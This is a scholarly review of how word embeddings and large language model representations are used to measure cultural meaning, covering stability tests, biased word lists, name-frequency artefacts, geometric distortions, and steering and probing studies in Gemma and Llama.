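Guilbeault and colleagues want to connect the two kinds of culture in one geometry. Evans, who also worked on *The Geometry of Culture*, and his co-authors describe culture as a field with many dimensions and a person as a path through it, shaped by what that person has read, learned and lived through. The field is the sum of all the paths. They distinguish four levels of culture: individual worldviews; the small cultures of families and friends; the cultures of organisations, markets and movements; and the spirit of an age, such as Berlin in the 1920s. They apply the same vector geometry to all four. They propose that a culture is most real at the level where people cluster most tightly and are most clearly separated from others. This makes coherence, one of the structuralist premises, a quantity that may rise in wartime and fall in peace.

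An embedding program will place people or papers in a space whether or not a cultural field exists, so the argument depends on successful predictions. Guilbeault and colleagues cite a study in which a language model trained before the COVID-19 pandemic predicted the attitudes and arguments of Republicans and Democrats on vaccine mandates. They also cite work that uses an embedding of citations to find twin papers, meaning papers that made nearly the same discovery at about the same time. This is weaker evidence of prediction because the method identifies twins partly by surrounding papers that appeared after the discovery.

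They propose a harder test, based on historian Paul Forman's argument that a revolt against causality in Weimar Germany made physicists there receptive to quantum mechanics. One model would learn from texts from Weimar Germany and another from texts from a different culture with the same technical knowledge. If Forman was right, quantum mechanics should be closer to existing ideas in the first model. The comparison texts would be hard to find because physicists in other countries read many of the same journals and exchanged ideas with German colleagues.

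Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge that language models reproduce typical opinions better than the differences between individuals. The geometry may therefore work less well for one person's path than for a whole society, even if the formulas are the same. They also expect prediction to become harder as measurement improves, which they playfully call an uncertainty principle, after Heisenberg's. For example, if a pollster identifies a group of voters with similar opinions, campaigns will write messages for that group, and its opinions will change. Language models speed up this change because the same systems that measure a culture now write, recommend and persuade within it. A researcher who trains an embedding on texts from the 2020s will find associations that came from language models, and will have to decide whose culture those associations represent.

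## Tests of whether the measurements can be trusted

Sociologists who used word embeddings usually checked them against a few ratings or word lists they had chosen themselves. Other researchers, many of them computer scientists, looked for conditions under which the measurements fail. They resampled the texts, swapped the word lists, surveyed people on more dimensions and searched the vectors for patterns unrelated to meaning.

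### Neighbours that change with the documents

The simplest way to explore an embedding is to list the words nearest to a given word. In sports articles from the *New York Times*, the words nearest to "marijuana" include "cocaine", "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions". In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), Antoniak and Mimno asked whether such a list reflects how a group of people uses language or depends on which documents happened to be in the collection.

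Researchers have used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, to check how much an embedding's results depend on particular documents. They draw documents at random from the corpus, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the original. Some documents appear more than once, and any given document is missing from about 37% of samples. The researchers train a new embedding on each sample and compare the results. If a single long article about a doping scandal put "steroid" near "marijuana", "steroid" will rank lower among the words closest to "marijuana" in the samples that lack the article.

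According to *Word Embeddings* (2020), Antoniak and Mimno compared lists using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If two lists of ten words share five, the coefficient is 5/15, or 0.33. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the percentage of shared words, which would be 50% in this example, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

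Antoniak and Mimno found that small changes in the corpus had large effects on a word's nearest neighbours with every algorithm they tried. The effects were stronger in small corpora, so they matter more to a sociologist with one newspaper's sports section than to an engineer with billions of words.

A list of neighbours is a severe test, though. If the tenth word has a cosine of 0.612 and the fifteenth 0.604, a change of 0.01 can replace one with the other without affecting any sensible conclusion. A semantic axis averages over many words, so some of these errors cancel out. Kozlowski and colleagues got narrow intervals from separate parts of their corpus, which suggests that axes can be stable when the corpus has billions of words.

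Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging distances over several bootstrap samples and never relying on a single embedding, which means training the model many times. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) also shows that resampling documents can underestimate or overestimate error, compared with a method based on how well each vector reproduces the word's co-occurrence counts. A rare word used in the same way in many documents has similar counts in every sample, so it looks stable even if its vector fits those few counts badly. A word that is very common in only a few documents looks unstable. For example, if all its occurrences come from three documents, about 31% of samples will omit at least two of them.

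Whether that last kind of variation is an error depends on the question. A sociologist who treats one court's rulings as evidence of how American judges think has reason to ask how the results would change without the longest ruling, but a historian who studies only that court and has all its rulings does not.

### The words at the ends of an axis

Computer scientists call the words that define an axis or an association test "seeds". In *Bad Seeds* (2021), Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists of seeds from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work on bias, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list for one paper.

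Some of the lists already contained the association they were supposed to measure. One for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a researcher who used it to test whether texts associate women with housework would probably find that they do. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", "jail" and "poverty", which may appear near a group's names because of how its members live, even if the writers have nothing against the group.

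To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on small corpora, including Goodreads reviews of romances and of history and biography. They took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each came to the average of a list of unpleasant words. The six lists gave consistent results in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so a scholar comparing how negatively the two sets of reviews portray women could reach different conclusions with different lists. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because one list began with "woman", "women" and "she", while another consisted of words like "baker", "nanny" and "socialite", which are stereotypes about women rather than words for them.

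The significance test that Caliskan and colleagues used only regroups the chosen words, so it can't show whether other words would have given the same result.

Antoniak and Mimno also checked whether two lists are separated along the axis that the lists define. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the axis and took the difference between the lists' average ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Words for career and for family scored 0.93 on Wikipedia text. Lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.05, partly because "Harris" and "Robinson" were on both. The same overlap had kept Garg's team from studying Black Americans.

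How the words are paired doesn't affect an axis computed as a plain average of differences, but it can greatly change one computed by principal components analysis, the method Bolukbasi and colleagues used. An invented example in two dimensions shows this. The first coordinate is gender, and the second separates words for relatives from pronouns.

| Pairing | Differences | Average difference | First principal component |
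|---|---|---|---|
| he–she, uncle–aunt | (2, 0), (2, 0) | (2, 0) | gender, 100% of variance |
| he–aunt, uncle–she | (2, −3), (2, 3) | (2, 0) | relatives or pronouns, 69% of variance |

Here "he" is (1, 0), "she" is (−1, 0), "uncle" is (1, 3) and "aunt" is (−1, 3). The average is the same in both rows, but the component changes from gender to something else.

On real text, Antoniak and Mimno found that a single component dominated for Bolukbasi's gender pairs, but that none did after they shuffled the pairs. With class pairs from Kozlowski and colleagues, however, the leading component explained more variance after shuffling than before. A researcher therefore can't use the share of variance alone to decide whether an axis measures what its name suggests.

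Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to trace where a word list came from, compare it with alternatives, and publish it with the reasons for choosing it. Following this advice can show that two reasonable lists give different results, but not which result is right.

In *Forging Better Axes* (2023), Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston looked for a way to compare lists of word pairs. If several pairs express the same distinction, the arrows between their words should be roughly parallel. Boutyline and Johnston measured how parallel the arrows are with a score called PairDir, and found that it predicted the accuracy of an axis better than other measures of agreement among pairs. *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a tutorial with code for the method, tries adding randomly constructed pairs to an existing list. The highest-scoring of these, vomitous–dense, scores only 0.057.

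A researcher can calculate PairDir without any human ratings, which makes it useful for historical corpora. But the pairs' differences can also be parallel because they share something other than the concept. Suppose again that each pair's difference is the true direction, with length 1, plus a quirk of length 2 at right angles to it and to the other quirks. The cosine between any two differences is then 1/5, or 0.2. Now suppose that in a second list the quirks still have length 2 but share a part of length 1, as they might if every pair consisted of a word and its negation. The cosine between any two differences doubles to 0.4, so the second list scores higher on PairDir. Yet averaging more pairs from the first list brings the axis ever closer to the true direction, while the second list's axis can never have a cosine above 0.71 with that direction.

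### Which beliefs about people embeddings recover

Earlier checks of word embeddings against people's judgments had mostly covered a few dimensions, especially gender. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, covered seventeen: evaluation, potency, activity, age, gender, five racial and ethnic categories, and seven institutions, such as the family, medicine and politics. They had 247 people on Mechanical Turk rate 57 identities, such as "judge", "toddler", "thug" and "Republican", with 15 ratings for each identity. Respondents estimated that 42.4% of thugs and 47.3% of criminals are Black, the highest figures for any identity.

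Joseph and Morgan then calculated the same positions from twelve public embeddings, with several word lists and five published formulas for placing a word on an axis. They repeated the analysis on three older surveys. The average correlation with the surveys was 0.32 over all combinations. That average includes combinations a careful researcher would avoid, but it is well below the correlations for gender that earlier studies had reported.

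Accuracy depended more on the dimension being measured than on the method. Embeddings recovered links to institutions best, and evaluation and potency better than activity. Gender was the only visible trait they recovered well, and they recovered race and age poorly. No embedding was best for every dimension, and nine of the twelve gave the highest correlation for at least one. The formula for placing words made little difference, and so did the word list, except for gender. There, using the words on the survey's own scale instead of pairs such as "he" and "she" lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

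Most of the difference in accuracy between dimensions came from how much the identities varied in the survey, and the correlation between that variation and the embeddings' accuracy was 0.91. This pattern can arise even if embeddings are equally precise for every dimension. For example, if an embedding adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each identity's true position, its correlation with the true positions will be about 0.71 when they have a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.29 when their standard deviation is 0.3. The poor result for race may therefore partly reflect the choice of identities, since respondents associated few of them strongly with one race. Joseph and Morgan say that a set of heavily racialised but gender-neutral identities might have reversed the results for race and gender.

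They also tested whether the dimensions that vary most are important in social life. Another 402 people answered questions such as which of four identities a mother is most likely to also have. The dimensions that best explained their answers were generally those on which the survey ratings varied most, and so those that embeddings recovered best. For example, people rarely paired a good identity with a bad one.

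For individual beliefs, Joseph and Morgan took pairs of identities that the survey clearly separated and counted how often an embedding put them in the same order. They used the best method for each dimension, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. On average, 74.9% of the orderings matched the survey, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was almost perfect for identities at the extremes and much more variable in the middle. The embedding ranked "thug" and "criminal" correctly on the scale for Black in every comparison but did worse with "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan could not explain why.

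One cautious approach is to study only the most extreme results. This limits what a sociologist can ask, because many interesting categories, such as the lower middle class, are in the middle by definition. The sociologist also has to know which results people would consider extreme, because an embedding can put a word at the end of an axis by mistake.

The choice of test words also affects claims about removing bias. Joseph and Morgan tested an embedding from which Bolukbasi's team had removed the gender direction. The correlation between that direction and people's beliefs about gender was only 0.05 for the occupations the team had used, but 0.4 for the identities in the new survey.

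### Fitting an axis to human ratings

Instead of choosing opposed words, a researcher can choose the direction that best predicts existing ratings. Austin van Loon and Jeremy Freese did this for the three dimensions of affect control theory in *Word Embeddings Reveal How Fundamental Sentiments Structure Natural Language* (2023). They trained a program on words that people had already rated and used it to predict the ratings of other words from their vectors. In its simplest form, such a prediction is a regression:

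predicted rating = b₀ + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + b₃₀₀w₃₀₀

where w₁ to w₃₀₀ are the numbers in a word's vector. Apart from the constant b₀, this is the dot product of the word with a vector **b**, so the regression also yields a direction. With 300 coefficients and perhaps a thousand rated words, the fit can follow accidents in the ratings. Researchers usually penalise large coefficients for this reason, and test the result on words that they left out of the fitting.

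Van Loon and Freese's best predictions for such words correlated with survey ratings at above 0.85 for evaluation, 0.80 for potency and 0.75 for activity. These correlations are much higher than Joseph and Morgan's average, though activity is again the weakest. Text therefore contains a lot of information about affective meaning, more than an axis between a few opposed words recovers. But the regression has an advantage in this comparison because it is fitted to people's ratings of many other words.

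Bhatia and Walasek (2023) combined language data with laboratory ratings of words to predict implicit attitudes, the kind the implicit association test measures. Their correlations were substantially higher than those of existing methods, and their predictions matched implicit attitudes more closely than people's stated attitudes did. This partly answers the objection that text contains only opinions people express deliberately. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) tests a compromise that combines opposed words with ratings in the hope of reducing the errors in both.

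All these methods need ratings, which hardly exist for the periods where embeddings would be most useful. A researcher could fit **b** to modern ratings, align the 1910 embedding with the modern one and apply **b** to it, but would have to assume that the direction meant the same in 1910. A regression can also use anything in the vectors that correlates with the ratings. If pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, frequency will help to predict evaluation, even for words left out of the fitting. The regression may then give the wrong evaluation for a group whose names are rare.

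### Names and their frequency

Rare names can make these measurements unreliable. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) applied the word embedding association test to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Van Loon was a sociologist at Stanford, and the team also included a computer scientist and a psychologist.

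Most of the areas had too few tweets to train their own embedding, so the researchers trained a shared model on a sample from all the areas, then continued its training on 500,000 tweets from one area at a time. They did this five times for each area and averaged the scores. A high score meant that pleasant words were closer to typically white names and unpleasant words were closer to typically Black names.

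The scores correlated with five other measures of racial bias and segregation. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which equal the correlations when there are no controls. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
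| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five relationships remained significant with the standard controls for poverty, population, density, education, rural households and census division. But three had the opposite sign from the one expected. For example, areas where white people expressed more racial resentment had lower scores for anti-Black language.

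None of the relationships remains significant in the last row, which controls for the share of all the names in an area's tweets that were typically Black. This suggests that how often the names appear explains the relationships. Writers use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near one another. Rare names therefore lie closer to negative words, whatever people say about those who have them. Black names are rare on Twitter where few Black people live, so the test gives a high score there.

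A toy example shows how this can happen without any prejudice in the text. Let the second coordinate reflect only frequency.

| Name | Cosine with a pleasant word at (0.8, 0.6) | Cosine with an unpleasant word at (0.8, −0.6) | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common name, (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Rare name, (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.34 |

The two names differ only in how common they are, yet the test associates one with pleasant words and the other with unpleasant ones.

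Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the scores add nothing significant beyond the name frequencies. The evidence is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12, and the standard controls had already brought it to −0.12. The coefficients for the other four measures shrank by more than half. The study means that Caliskan's finding about European American and African American names needs a check on frequency, though it doesn't show that every earlier result with names was an artefact. Van Loon and colleagues cite work by Wolfe and Caliskan in which the bias against minority groups' names was closely related to how often the names occurred.

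Van Loon and colleagues propose controlling for the relative frequency of the words or using embeddings that don't encode frequency. The control worked here because they had 214 areas to compare. A researcher with a single corpus can't run such a regression and can at best match the two lists for frequency, which may be impossible if one group's names are all rare. Van Loon and colleagues also worry about other unnoticed biases, since a long list of ordinary controls had failed to reveal this one.

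### Vectors in a narrow cone

The vectors' overall arrangement can also distort a cosine. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (2017), Mimno and Thompson found that word vectors crowd into a narrow cone pointing away from the context vectors, rather than spreading out in all directions. The cone's tightness depends on the ratio of real to fake pairs in training. Related algorithms needn't produce a cone, so it comes from the method and not from language.

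Levy and Goldberg's equation suggests why. For a word and a context that appear together exactly as often as they would by chance, the target dot product is −log k, where k is the number of fake pairs for each real one, or about −1.6 when k = 5. An average word should therefore point away from an average context, and if all the words point away from the same average context, they point in roughly the same direction.

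Suppose that two unrelated words have vectors of length 1 at a right angle. Add to both the same vector, with length 2 and at right angles to them. Their cosine rises from 0 to

4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

The cosine between two words that originally pointed in opposite directions rises from −1 to 0.6. In such a space, a cosine of 0.8 does not indicate similarity, and comparing it with a cosine from an embedding trained with a different k makes little sense.

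Semantic axes are less affected, because subtracting "poor" from "rich" removes whatever the two words share. But the words projected onto the axis still contain the shared part. If that part is at a right angle to the axis, the projections shrink but keep their signs. Otherwise, it shifts every word towards the same end. For example, a shift of 0.3 moves words at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 (as dot products, before division by the words' lengths), so all three appear to lie on the rich side. Stoltz and colleagues note that researchers commonly count any word with a cosine above zero as belonging to a concept. In an embedding with a strong shared direction, that could include most of the vocabulary.

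The usual remedy is centring, or subtracting the average word vector from every word vector. In 2017, Jiaqi Mu and colleagues proposed also removing the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Van Loon and colleagues mention this method as a way to make embeddings less sensitive to frequency. In the toy example, subtracting the shared vector restores the original cosines exactly.

With real embeddings, the average vector depends on which words the researcher includes. A vocabulary of three million entries, mostly rare names and misspellings, has a different average from one of 50,000 common words. Removing further directions is riskier, because some differences between common and rare words are also differences in meaning. "Doctor" is more common than "physician" and also less formal, so an analyst who removes frequency may remove some formality too. Centring also does not fix the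 deeper problem Park and colleagues pointed out, which is that training leaves the angles between words partly undetermined.

### Instability, wrong targets and wrong populations

Instability is the easiest failure to find, because an unstable estimate changes when the researcher resamples the documents or retrains the model. More text and averaging both reduce instability. But a stable estimate can still measure the wrong thing. Van Loon and colleagues averaged five runs for each area, which made the scores steadier but didn't remove the effect of name frequency. A bootstrap on the same tweets could have given a narrow interval around a score that mostly measured how rare the names were. To find such an error, a researcher has to think of another explanation and measure it, as van Loon's team did, or compare the estimate with evidence that doesn't share its faults.

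An estimate that is accurate for the people who wrote the texts may be wrong for the people the researcher wants to describe. An embedding trained on tweets from Detroit may accurately show how Detroit's Twitter users write and still misrepresent the city's residents. Resampling the texts can't reveal this, because every sample comes from the same group of people. The word lists can also come from the wrong population. Antoniak and Mimno point out that researchers take lists of names from the American census and apply them to Wikipedia, whose authors may live anywhere.

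Checking an embedding against a survey doesn't always help, since the survey's respondents may also be unrepresentative. Joseph and Morgan assumed that their respondents on Mechanical Turk could represent American culture, a common assumption in social psychology. Van Loon's team measured implicit bias using data from people who had visited a public website, with between 368 and 237,576 sessions per area. If both the writers and the raters are better educated than average, an embedding and a survey can agree closely while both misrepresent everyone else. Checking this would require ratings from the people missing from the texts, which a researcher can collect for Detroit today but not for a city in 1910.

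## The sociologists' method applied inside large language models, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Austin Kozlowski and Andrei Boutyline, two sociologists who knew these problems from word embeddings, began to build the same axes inside large language models. Kozlowski had led the study of class in *The Geometry of Culture*, and Boutyline had worked with Johnston on a score for comparing lists of word pairs. Boutyline and Johnston had also repeated the survey behind the 1958 atlas of 360 words, which provided new ratings for checking the results.

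The new survey kept the atlas's words and its 20 scales and added scales for social qualities, such as free–unfree and equal–unequal. Its 1,750 respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Quotas made them roughly representative of the American population, whereas the 1958 raters had all been students. Each person rated only part of the list, so each average comes from about 24 answers. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average of 24 has a standard error of 0.3. If the true averages also have a standard deviation of 1, a perfect measure would correlate with the survey averages at about 0.96, so sampling error alone would not explain a much lower correlation.

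### Token embeddings in Gemma 3

A large language model starts from token embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Like word2vec's vectors, they don't depend on context, so *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) could apply the 2019 method almost unchanged. The paper used the versions of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

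The researchers dropped the 59 survey words that consist of more than one token, which left 301. They also dropped twelve scales. Some nearly duplicated others, the ratings for liberal–conservative varied too much, and scales such as deserving–undeserving had too few pairs of opposites. For each of the remaining 28 scales, they built an axis from ten pairs of opposites and projected the words onto it.

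The correlations between projections and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, so the axes account for 9% to 49% of the variation in the ratings. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave moderately weaker results. These large models did not clearly improve on the 2019 embeddings, which had done about as well for class and better for gender, though on a different list of words.

The relations between scales matched the survey better. In the survey, two scales correlate if, for example, people tend to rate the same words as both soft and kind. The researchers measured the same relation in the 12-billion-parameter model in three ways and compared each result with the survey.

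| Relation between two scales in the model | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|
| Correlation of projections, 301 survey words | 0.82 |
| Correlation of projections, whole vocabulary | 0.73 |
| Cosine between the two axes | 0.76 |

The last row matters most because the cosine between two axes doesn't depend on the list of words. Projections can correlate because of which words are on the list, as they would if the list had many puppies and thieves but few hard-hearted nurses. Many of the cosines were below 0.05 and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3, so the axes overlap modestly, but largely where people's ratings also overlap.

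The first three principal components of the projections together explained between 40% and 55% of the variance. If the scales had been unrelated, each component would have explained 3.6%. The survey's first three components explained more of the variance than the models' did, and the two sets also differed in content.

| Component | Survey | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "fraud" and "thief" against "graceful" and "peace" | bad–good has the highest loading |
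| 2 | "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | "plain" and "slow" against "spicy" and "fiery" |
| 3 | "plain" and "chair" against "tornado" and "puppies" | "calm" and "slow" against "rapid" and "danger" |

Evaluation comes first and activity third in both columns. In place of potency, Gemma has a dimension the researchers call "vibrancy", and the scales that load most highly on it are blank–colourful and bland–savoury.

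### What whitening removes

All these cosines use the ordinary angle between vectors. Park and colleagues had chosen a different measure, which puts two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. They call such concepts causally separable. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

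To find this measure without listing every concept, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption leads to a family of possible measures, of which they use the simplest:

⟨**a**, **b**⟩ = **a**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ **b**

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how far the vocabulary spreads in each direction. Multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then taking ordinary dot products gives the same result. This operation, called whitening, shrinks the directions along which words vary a lot and stretches those along which they vary little, until the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions. Park and colleagues tried the measure on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, and most pairs of concepts were nearly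 at right angles. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms.

For example, if the vocabulary's vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, whitening halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged.

| | Kind–cruel axis | Soft–hard axis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before whitening | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 |
| After whitening | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

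A word exactly along the soft–hard axis, as "blanket" might be, has a projection of 0.6 on the kind–cruel axis before whitening and 0 afterwards. If people rate blankets as rather kind, the whitened space can no longer reproduce their rating.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline found that whitening in Gemma lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, which would reduce a correlation of 0.50 to 0.40. They conclude that the overlaps between axes reflect real associations and that removing them distorts the concepts.

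Another possible explanation is that whitening also stretches the directions in which words hardly vary, which would amplify noise if those directions contain mostly noise. Shrinking only the few directions of greatest spread would help to distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the result isn't evidence against using the measure for steering, which is Park and colleagues' purpose. They state that their assumption applies to words drawn from the vocabulary, not to words drawn from running text, where separable concepts may well be correlated.

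### The middle layers of Llama

Engineers who monitor or steer a model usually work in its middle layers, where a word's vector depends on the text around it. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, moved the test to these layers, using two Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. To get a single vector for a word such as "army", they gave the model four short prompts that asked it to define the word, describe it or list associations with it. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and then over the four prompts. They used layer 8 of the small model, about 30% of the way through, and layer 40 of the large one, halfway through. They chose these layers because earlier trials had shown the clearest structure in them.

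A word no longer had to be a single token, so the researchers could keep all 360 words from the survey. They used 32 scales and again built each axis from ten pairs of opposites. The correlations with human ratings ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8 and were slightly higher in the small model than in the large one. The best scales correlated more strongly with human ratings than any had in Gemma's token embeddings, although the models, words and scales also differed. The cosines between axes again predicted which scales correlate in people's ratings.

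When the researchers projected the 360 words onto the axes, three components accounted for more than 70% of the variance. As in Gemma, this figure partly depends on the words. For a harder test, Kozlowski and Boutyline applied principal components analysis to the 32 axis vectors themselves. Each vector has 3,072 numbers in the small model and 8,192 in the large one. Three components accounted for over 45% of the variance in the small model and over 33% in the large one. If all the axes had been equally long and at right angles to each other, each component would have accounted for 3.1%, or about 9% for three.

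The model and the survey each had three components, but only evaluation matched closely between them. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the combinations of one set of components that best match combinations of the other. All three dimensions then matched well, so the two sets of components span similar spaces, though searching for the best match always makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is. Because the original components did not match one by one, a researcher can't take the model's second component and call it potency.

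Potency may be hard to separate from evaluation in text generally. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) fitted directions in a GloVe embedding to people's ratings of 13,915 words for valence, arousal and dominance, which closely resemble evaluation, activity and potency. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. He then used Reddit comments to place 27 emotions on these directions. Across the emotions, valence and dominance correlated at 0.96, so dominance added almost nothing. After he removed the part it shared with valence, anger and disgust had relatively more dominance than fear and nervousness, as theories of emotion predict, which suggests that the embedding did contain information about power but the overlap with valence largely hid it.

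### Why steering spills over

If the axes for beautiful–ugly and soft–hard are not at a right angle, moving a word along one must also move it along the other. Let **w** be a word's vector, and let **f** and **g** be two axes of length 1. Kozlowski and Boutyline steer the word by adding α|**w**|**f**, where α is 0.33, so the added vector is a third as long as the word's own. The word's position on the other axis becomes

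(**w** + α|**w**|**f**) · **g** = **w** · **g** + α|**w**| cos(**f**, **g**)

Suppose the vector for "piano" has length 1 and is steered by 0.33 towards beautiful. If the cosine between beautiful–ugly and soft–hard is 0.3, the vector also moves 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.1, towards soft. It moves less than 0.01 along an axis whose cosine with beautiful–ugly is 0.02, and about 0.1 in the negative direction along an axis whose cosine is −0.3.

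This is true of any vectors, whether or not they mean anything, so Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether the model's answers follow the same pattern. They asked the model whether it associated "piano" more with soft or hard, and compared the probabilities of the two answers with and without steering towards beautiful. They added the steering vector only where the word "piano" appeared in the prompt, not at the position from which the model produces its answer. The steering could therefore affect the answer only by changing the information about the piano that reached later layers.

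Over all pairs of different axes, the size and direction of this spillover closely followed the cosine. This finding supports the researchers' axes as well as the idea of spillover, because the cosines between the axes would not have predicted the answers if the later layers had used quite different directions to decide what is soft. In the study of Gemma's token embeddings, the most closely aligned axes had shifted the answers by about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and by less in the larger ones. Earlier researchers had noticed such side effects of steering but mostly treated them as random.

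Measuring spillover in percentage points can make it look smaller than it is. In a small Qwen model, many pairs of axes seemed to have no effect on each other because the model's answer already had a probability near 100%. A push that raises a probability from 50% to 62% would raise one of 99% only to 99.4%. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the change on a logarithmic scale, the cluster of apparent zero effects disappeared.

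Spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the small one, but steering also had only about a tenth of the effect on the intended scale. The weaker spillover therefore doesn't show that larger models keep their concepts more separate. Kozlowski and Boutyline infer that the large model responds less to steering in general. The choice of layer may also contribute. By layer 40, the vectors for later words in the prompt may already contain information about the piano from earlier layers, and changing the vector for "piano" at that point can't alter it. Steering the large model at several layers would show how much this matters.

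### Three components or hundreds of dimensions

In 2019, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans concluded that a faithful model of cultural associations needs many more than three dimensions. The later studies emphasise how much fits into three, and Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline write that a great deal of semantic information is "surprisingly low-dimensional". These claims don't conflict, because they describe different sets of vectors. The 2019 figure of 3.4% for the first component came from the full vectors of 50,000 words, while the later figures of 45% and 33% come from 32 axes alone.

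An invented case shows that both can be true of one space. Take 30 axes of length 1 in a space of 3,072 dimensions and divide them into three groups of ten. In each group, let 40% of every axis's squared length lie along one shared direction and the other 60% along a direction of its own, at right angles to everything else. Without centring, each group's main component has a share of

(10 × 0.4 + 0.6) / 30 = 15.3%

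so three components hold 46% of the variance in the axes, much as in the small Llama. Now let the words in the same space vary equally in all 3,072 dimensions. Any three directions then hold only 0.1% of the variance among the words.

The small number of components is therefore partly due to the rating scales. At least half of the 32 scales came from the 1958 list, and people can apply those to almost anything. A list with edible–inedible, urban–rural and Catholic–Protestant would probably have needed more components. Kozlowski and Boutyline acknowledge that 32 scales can never need more than 32 components. The 2019 study had already found the same contrast between scales and full vectors in word2vec.

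The remaining variance in the axes is harder to interpret. Some of it must reflect real meaning, since beautiful and kind are different qualities even if people often find them together. Some must come from quirks of the ten pairs, which averaging reduces but doesn't remove. The three components might account for a larger share of the variance if the axes were cleaner, but that result would still apply only to the chosen qualities. Guilbeault and colleagues, including Evans, still describe cultures as high-dimensional in 2026, and the Llama results are consistent with that.

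### Political perspective as a direction

The Gemma study left out the liberal–conservative scale. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for that distinction by fitting a direction to known scores rather than choosing opposed words. Van Loon and Freese had used the same approach for affective ratings in word embeddings.

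The scores, called DW-NOMINATE, come from political scientists, who calculate them from how members of the United States Congress vote. They run from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. Kim and colleagues took all 552 politicians with scores for the Congress of 2019 to 2021, including the president. For each one they asked a model to generate a statement by that politician and started the answer with "In 2019", the name and "said that". They recorded the output of every attention head, a part of a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens. The version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters has 1,024 of them. For each head they looked for the weights **θ** that minimise

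Σ (yᵢ − **θ** · **xᵢ**)² + λ|**θ**|²

where yᵢ is a politician's score, **xᵢ** is the head's output and the last term penalises large weights. They fitted the weights on half of the politicians and predicted the scores of the other half.

| Rank correlation with the scores | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average of the best 32 heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
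| Best single head, non-linear prediction | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |

A small neural network that could fit a curve did no better than a straight line in two of the three language models, and only slightly better in the third, Vicuna. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the linear representation hypothesis for political ideology.

How much the direction captures beyond party membership is less obvious. Suppose that the two parties are equally large and don't overlap on the scores. If a prediction sorts everyone into the right party, its rank correlation with the scores is

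0.75 + 0.25 r

where r is the average rank correlation within the parties. A method that knew everyone's party but ordered the members at random would thus reach 0.75. A correlation of 0.854 needs an r of about 0.4. On these assumptions the direction does distinguish moderates from radicals within a party, but much less well than the overall figure suggests.

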